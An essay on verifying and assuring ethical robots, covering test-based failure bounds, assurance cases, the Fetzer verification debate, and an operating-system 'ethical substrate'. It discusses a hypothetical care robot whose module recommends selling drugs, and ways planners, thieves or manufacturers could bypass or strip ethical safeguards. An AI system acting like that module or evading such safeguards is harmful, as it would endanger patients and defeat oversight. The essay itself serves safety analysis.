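For the learned parts, most of the evidence comes from testing. Suppose a robot violates its code with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a violation is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

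n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. If the true rate were any higher, a record of that length with no violations would occur less than 5% of the time.

After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If each trial takes five minutes, one robot would need more than 28 years of continuous work. If one trial has a violation, the same bound takes about 4.7 million trials. Sifakis mentions critical systems that may fail only about once in 100 million hours, a level he says AI components alone can't currently guarantee. Testing for that level directly would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for one robot.

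Ravichandran and colleagues also tried RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot, which carried out none of 35 harmful requests. If the requests are treated as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 8%. That is optimistic, because the requests were five wordings of each of seven behaviours. If a system that fails on one wording tends to fail on the others, the test is closer to seven independent trials, and a system that fails a third of the time has about a 6% chance of passing all seven.

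A success rate is even harder to use when the number of trials is missing. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with a success rate of 96%. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google didn't disclose the number of trials. The robot's true failure rate could be as high as 18% if it succeeded in 24 out of 25 trials, but only about 5% if it succeeded in 2,400 out of 2,500.

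The calculation assumes that every trial and every later use comes from the same mix of situations. Three million clean trials on a quiet ward give no such bound for a ward full of visitors, because p may be different there. The old trials are still useful evidence if the wards are similar, but somebody has to argue that they are.

Changing the model also voids the bound, because the trials tested different parameters. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 and version 2.5 on 10 November. To complete three million five-minute trials in the 103 days between them, the developers would have needed about 100 robots working day and night. Hansen and Xu write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the planning model can hand over movement to any vision-language-action model. Trials with one pair of models don't cover another, so replacing either model voids the bound. Adding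 a sentence to the constitution does too, since it alters the input to every decision.

By contrast, if the developers replace the planner but leave the gate unchanged, a proof about the gate still holds, and they have to repeat only the planner's tests.

### Assurance cases

A hospital will therefore have proofs about some parts of a robot, test results about others, and procedures for the staff. An assurance case combines them in a structured argument. It starts with a main claim, divides this into narrower claims, and continues until there is evidence for each. Part of the case for a delivery robot might be:

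| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The gate blocks every command to enter a bay without permission | A proof about the gate's program |
| The robot fails to detect a person in its path less than once in 1,000 encounters | Trials on this ward, by day and by night |
| A nurse can stop the robot at any moment | Tests of the stop button and staff training records |
| The rules are acceptable to the people they affect | Consultation with patients and staff, and a review of complaints |

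Zoe Porter and colleagues proposed a reusable template for ethical assurance cases in 2023. Its main claim is that using a particular system for a particular purpose in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. Four arguments, all supported by transparency, underpin this claim. Three are that the system brings benefits, causes no unjustified harm and respects people's autonomy. The fourth, about justice, concerns whether the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected.

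The template covers the choice of code, which a proof of compliance does not justify. Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary robot taxi service in a city centre. Suppose the taxis reduce injuries overall but increase them among cyclists. Neither a proof that the taxis follow their code nor an average injury rate would reveal the increase. The template requires the company to explain why cyclists should bear the extra risk, and a regulator can dispute the explanation.

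The weakness of an assurance case is that the links between its claims usually rest on judgement. A case can have good evidence for every listed claim and still omit an important one, such as a claim about what the robot does when two patients call at once. Reviewers therefore have to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

Jindal and colleagues drew on ISO 10218-1:2025, which covers the physical hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which gives guidance on limiting power and force when robots work beside people. Engineers wrote these standards for traditional automation, but a limit on force applies just as well when a neural network chooses the movement. The standards help support a claim that the robot won't crush anybody's hand, but they don't help show that it respects a patient's refusal.

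Safety standards also affect how much an assurance case can rely on the learned model. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can stop a robot when someone comes too close, which Parada calls a key requirement of the standards for robots that work with people. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the ability of the company's models to stop when people enter the work area "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An assurance case that needs a dependable stop should rely on a separate sensor and brake certified for that purpose.

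### Whether machine ethics can rest on learning alone

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu object to relying on machine learning alone because, they argue, ethical principles are statements that have to be applied to circumstances absent from past data. In the paper by Nallur and colleagues, they say that modern machine learning has no way to express such statements, and they conclude that automating ethics by machine learning alone is "mathematically impossible".

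They add that nobody can coherently call a learned system unfair without a definition of fairness, which is itself a statement. They also hold that a machine can't genuinely learn a principle like double effect.

A trained network receives the present situation as input, so the absence of that situation from past data is not enough to prove their point. In the live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, someone asked whether to use the knife on whatever was on the chopping board. The model allowed it when the camera showed a banana and objected when it showed a hand, citing its rule against harming living things. The training data didn't need to include that exact scene.

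Bringsjord and Govindarajulu could answer that this model had a constitution, so it wasn't relying on learning alone. That is fair, but it makes their claim much less interesting, because a learned model that reads rules in English would then satisfy their demand for statements. They could also say that the model only imitates the use of a rule, and its refusal to cut the banana gives that view some support. But if the question is whether the robot behaves acceptably, reliable imitation would be enough.

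Louise Dennis, their co-author, sees the choice of method partly as an engineering problem. She thinks some settings need rigorous ethical reasoning behind every decision, while others need only a governor with clear rules around a learned system. In some, machine learning may be enough by itself, though its developers would need suitable training data, and many existing datasets contain cultural and other biases. All four authors still agree that most current applications with an ethical impact should use a formal approach.

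Learning alone doesn't currently provide a proof that a general-purpose robot will take only permissible actions. This is a limit of present methods more than a mathematical impossibility, since a trained network is a definite function and engineers can sometimes prove narrow properties of such a function.

RoboGuard's automaton can enforce a rule about weapons without error, but logic alone doesn't supply the fact that a hammer can be a weapon. The second language model is meant to supply it, but sometimes fails to. A programmer who tried to replace that model would have to list every object in the building that could hurt somebody, and add new ones as people brought them in.

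## From the proved design to the machine in use

A proof about a robot's gate covers its program, but patients deal with a computer, a pump and the wires between them. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that proof cannot extend to the physical machine. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as "compare the dose with the limit and block it if it is larger", and people can prove things about it, as they can about triangles. A program, as Fetzer used the word, makes a physical machine do something. People can learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never makes a conclusion certain. He concluded that verification as a general and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

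Ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's paper "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* and said he was attacking a promise nobody in their field had made. Fetzer replied that he had found the promise in the work of Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders. Hoare had written that people can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text, by deduction alone. But his sentence included the words "in any given environment", which some later quotations left out.

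With those words, Hoare's claim looks much like a conditional guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise had quoted the sentence without them in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). When a reader complained, Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either a program's physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right that a proof is impossible if it means the physical surroundings, but if it means the model, a proof is possible and is as useful as the model is accurate.

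Barwise regarded this as normal in applied mathematics. Astronomers also prove theorems about a model of the solar system, then rely on the model because it has predicted well. He thought models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and know how they work. Fetzer's own position was fairly close to this, since he wrote in an online discussion that he had consistently accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes verification lets engineers give up testing.

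Bringsjord, whose method for ethical robots is meant to provide formal guarantees, replied in 2015 that Fetzer's argument refutes itself. According to the summary in *When Logic Meets Engineering* (De Mol and Primiero, 2015), his objection is that Fetzer's position rests on the same fallibility that Fetzer attributes to computing. Presumably he means that Fetzer worked out his argument with a brain, which is also a physical system. If physical systems can't give us certainty about a proof, we can't be certain that Fetzer's argument is valid either.

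This is a good reply to anyone who claims to have proved with certainty that physical reasoners never achieve certainty, but it helps engineers much less. If Fetzer held his conclusion to be very probable instead of certain, it would still be a reason to test pumps. Even if his argument failed, that would not prove that a particular pump delivers the dose its program specifies. Fetzer established that the evidence for this has to come partly from experience, but he did not show that such evidence must be weak.

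### An ethical layer in the operating system

A working robot can still stop following its ethical code if somebody removes the software that enforces it. *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2015) opens with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company's robots no longer have ethical controls based on deontic logic, because these were expensive. The company installs a module called COLT to make the robots more empathetic. One robot is caring for a dying man whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets. It finds a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT selects this as the right course of action and instructs the robot to do the same.

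Their remedy is the ethical substrate, a layer in the robot's operating system that every action and every software change must pass. It sits between the sensors and motors below and all the planning and reasoning software above, including any software with its own ethical rules. COLT could still recommend selling drugs, but the robot could act on the recommendation only if it passed the layer. The layer matters because COLT's makers have neither the expertise nor a business reason to give it general ethical reasoning.

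Engineers can build safeguards more quickly in the higher software. But in the paper by Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu maintain that only safeguards in the substrate below it, the third of the Four Steps, give any guarantee that the selected code will stay in force, for example against cybercriminals. In 2015 they compared safeguards in the higher software to the speed limiters in many cars. Owners can find instructions online for disabling a limiter, and the car still drives well afterwards. Thieves who stole a military robot would have a much stronger motive to disable its ethical safeguards.

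### Two modules and a drug sale

Under this proposal, each module comes with a description. It lists what the module treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and what the module knows and can do. The module itself can work in any way at all, "even by throwing darts at a wall". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of a robot that has COLT and a second module, GEN, which gathers information. In plain English, the premises are:

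| Source | Premise |
|---|---|
| COLT | The robot must take care of the patient's needs |
| GEN | The patient needs money |
| GEN | The robot can do no other legal activity |
| General knowledge | If the robot takes care of a patient who needs money, it gives the patient money |
| General knowledge | If it gives money, it has money |
| General knowledge | If it has money, it sells drugs or does some other legal activity |
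| General knowledge | If it sells drugs, it commits an illegal act |
| The robot's own rules | Illegal acts are forbidden |

A local check combines one module's description with the robot's general knowledge and looks for a contradiction. The duty to take care of the patient is in COLT and the premise that he needs money is in GEN, so neither module alone requires the robot to do anything about that need. Both modules therefore pass, and would still pass if the check included the ban on illegal acts.

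A global check uses all eight premises together. It tests whether the robot could do everything obligatory and avoid everything forbidden:

1. The robot takes care of the patient's needs. (Its duty from COLT.)
2. The patient needs money, so the robot gives him money.
3. The robot therefore has money.
4. It therefore sells drugs or does some other legal activity.
5. It can do no other legal activity, so it sells drugs.
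6. It therefore commits an illegal act.
7. It commits no illegal act. (Its own rules.)

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so the robot can't meet all its obligations. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the theorem prover SNARK detected the inconsistency.

Lines 1 and 7 assume that the robot complies with its duty and its ban. The check needs this assumption because a robot can violate an obligation without logical contradiction. The published premises also differ slightly from the table, in that they include "take care of needs" as a plain fact in the robot's general knowledge. Taken literally, these premises mean that GEN's description leads to the drug sale even without COLT. The local check doesn't detect this only because it leaves out the robot's own rules.

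If the conflict appears while someone is installing a module, the substrate can reject the module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest repairing the premises with as few changes as possible. In this example, deleting any one of the eight premises removes the contradiction. The overseers would probably want to narrow COLT's duty, but deleting the ban on illegal acts or the fact that the patient needs money would be an equally small change. Engineers would have to specify which premises the repair program may not change.

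The substrate would have to repeat the check whenever the robot's facts change, because GEN may discover that a patient is poor months after the company installed COLT. The result also depends on the law. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention that COLT could invent an equally addictive drug that no law covers yet. Selling it would count as legal, so the contradiction would disappear.

### What the layer relies on

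The substrate is useful only if the other software can't bypass it. Suppose the robot's pump has a wireless connection that technicians use for maintenance. If the planner can reach that connection, it can send the pump a command that the substrate never receives. Placing the ethics in the operating system doesn't prevent this by itself. Like any run-time checker, the substrate needs sole control of the motors and pumps, which an ordinary program could also have.

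Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not meet this requirement themselves in 2015. They were adding ethical reasoning to an existing robot platform, DIARC, which used this reasoning only when the ethical system classed a situation as ethically charged. A robot that mistook a drug sale for an ordinary delivery would have carried out the sale without ethical reasoning. The two researchers acknowledged this failing and explained that their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots.

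The global check also relies on accurate descriptions. If COLT's makers had written only that it comforts patients, leaving out the duty to take care of their needs, COLT and GEN would have passed together. The makers of a module that contains a neural network may not know how to describe it accurately. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow that software might construct the descriptions, but Rice's theorem implies that no program can do this correctly for every module.

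The layer can still block a drug sale when the robot is about to act, whatever COLT's description contains. But it must first recognise the sale, and on camera, handing someone a packet of methamphetamine may look exactly like handing over a packet of painkillers.

Finally, the layer's own program may contain mistakes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted engineers to verify it as soon as possible, but they noted that very few people have the training. They had some hope for a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA that turned parts of verification into computer games non-experts could play.

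A more practical suggestion appears in one of their footnotes. If a program must supply a proof with each result, engineers need to verify only the small program that checks proofs, however large and complicated the prover is. But the checker still runs on an operating system, which could corrupt the checker's memory or let another program ignore its output.

### The seL4 kernel

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord took encouragement from recent work on verifying kernels. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. The best-known verified kernel is seL4. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues announced in 2009 that they had proved, with Isabelle checking every step, that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as an abstract specification requires. So the kernel never crashes, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

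The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware worked, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that about 600 lines of lower-level code were right. It took about 20 person-years, including time spent on tools that other projects could reuse, or roughly two lines of C per person per working day. At the same rate, an ethical substrate of 50,000 lines would take about 115 person-years, which is a good reason to keep the part that needs verifying small.

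By 2025, Paulson could describe the kernel as fully verified in all its functions. Klein told him that the developers still test several things:

- code in the verified kernel that the proof takes as an assumption;
- versions of the kernel with unverified configurations;
- whether the kernel's interface is what they intended;
- performance and timing;
- how the kernel works with other software.

The third item, whether the specification is the right one, is a familiar problem that arises even for a kernel, which has no ethical content. Still, the record of verified software is encouraging. Researchers who examined CompCert, a largely verified C compiler, found bugs in its unverified parts, and Paulson says the evidence suggests that people don't discover bugs in verified code. Testing alone is less reassuring, because software can fail in very specific circumstances. Paulson compares such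 software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

A kernel like seL4 could give the ethical layer sole access to the pump and stop all other software from reaching it, which would deal with one of the substrate's main weaknesses. But the kernel would protect any layer equally well, including one that enforced the burglars' code. The layer itself would also be harder to verify than the kernel in one respect, because people can state precisely which program may write to which part of memory, but it is much less clear how to specify when a robot is taking care of a patient's needs.

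### Updates and faults

An update can undermine a guarantee without changing the verified part. Suppose a gate compares each requested dose of morphine with a limit of 10, both in milligrams. The manufacturer then updates the pump's software, which now reads the requests as millilitres. If each millilitre contains 10 milligrams of morphine, a request for 5 delivers 50 milligrams. The theorem about the gate is still true, but the premise about the pump is now false. The substrate could detect this only if it treated the pump's software as a module and the description included the unit.

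In his reply in *Editorial Process Verification*, Fetzer raised the extreme case of missiles that could reprogram themselves on the way to their targets. He argued that nobody could verify such programs without a procedure for establishing their correctness as the missile constructed them, and he challenged his critics to demonstrate one in flight. The substrate has to certify every change, and that certification is a procedure of this kind. It can work when a new module comes with a proof, but a new version of a learned planner usually comes with test results, which the substrate can't turn into a proof.

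The ethical code will need updates too, for instance when doctors revise a safe dose or the overseers find a mistake. Letting the overseers change the code keeps its mistakes from being permanent, but it also lets anyone who steals their passwords change it. A hospital could require two people to approve each change. Engineers could prove that the software enforces this rule, but not that the two people will be careful or honest.

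Hardware faults can change a code without anyone's approval. A computer might store the limit of 10 milligrams as the binary number 00001010. If a fault flips the second digit from the left, which is worth 64, the limit becomes 74, and the gate will approve a dose of 70 milligrams. A proof about the gate's program normally assumes that the memory keeps whatever the program writes there.

Engineers can reduce this risk by storing three copies of the limit and using the value that at least two of them share. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming corrupted between inspections, and the faults are independent, the chance that two or more are corrupted is about 3 in 100 million. Overheating could damage all three at once, so the true risk may be much higher. Paulson gives overheating and low-voltage attacks as examples of what engineers might have to test for.

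### New settings and new owners

Barwise distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which has to do its job among real people. He observed that many so-called bugs occur because the designers failed to foresee some situation or some way people would use the system, not because the program contains an error. He called modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user well, which may require designers to know what she believes about the program, what she wants and what she can physically do.

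A robot might have to ask a nurse to confirm each dose of a strong painkiller. Its engineers test it on a quiet ward, where it asks three times a shift and the nurse reads each request. The hospital then moves it to a busy ward, where it asks 60 times a shift and the nurses soon start pressing "yes" without reading. The formula "a nurse has confirmed the dose" is true every time, and every proof that uses it is valid. But the engineers assumed that a nurse who confirms a dose has checked it, and on the new ward this is usually false.

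Some owners will want a different code. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a substrate would stop thieves from disabling a robot's ethics by trivial re-engineering. That seems right, but their later claim of a guarantee against cybercriminals is too strong. A thief who has the robot in a workshop can replace the whole operating system, including the substrate, or connect the motors to another computer. Manufacturers can make this harder with a chip that starts only software carrying their digital signature. This would defeat many thieves, though probably not a well-funded group that could also replace the chip.

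A signature also does not protect anyone from the manufacturer, who can sign a version without the substrate. In the 2084 story, the hospital robots had lost their ethical controls because the controls cost too much, not because anyone had hacked them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found that people can easily turn an ethical robot into an unethical one, and concluded that preventing misuse requires governance backed by legislation.

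### One design and many copies

As Paulson puts it, "If something is a theorem, it will always be a theorem." A proof about a gate's program therefore doesn't wear out, and engineers have to complete it only once for all the robots of that design. The other claims are about individual robots, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | When people need it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's program blocks every request above the limit | Proof | Once for each version of the program |
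| This robot runs that version | Comparison of the installed program with the approved one | Every time the robot starts |
| This robot's pump delivers the dose the program requests | Measurement | At regular intervals |
| Nothing else can operate this robot's pump | Inspection of the software and wiring | After every repair or update |

The second comparison has to run on something the robot's main software can't alter, such as a separate chip. Otherwise, a thief who replaced the gate could also make the robot report that the old gate was still there.

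A risk that is small for one robot can be large across a fleet. Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 robots, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of developing a fault that makes one of the proof's premises false. The manufacturer should expect about two such faults a year, and the chance of a year with none is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. The manufacturer could therefore have a proof that the design never requests an overdose, but probably still shouldn't promise that none of its robots will give one this year.

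A worn pump endangers one robot's patients, but every robot has the same design, so an error in the gate's program could endanger the patients of all 2,000 robots on the same day. Verification is especially valuable for a large fleet because it can rule out such program errors. It can't rule out a wrong limit in the formalised code, which would also be in every robot from the day of delivery.
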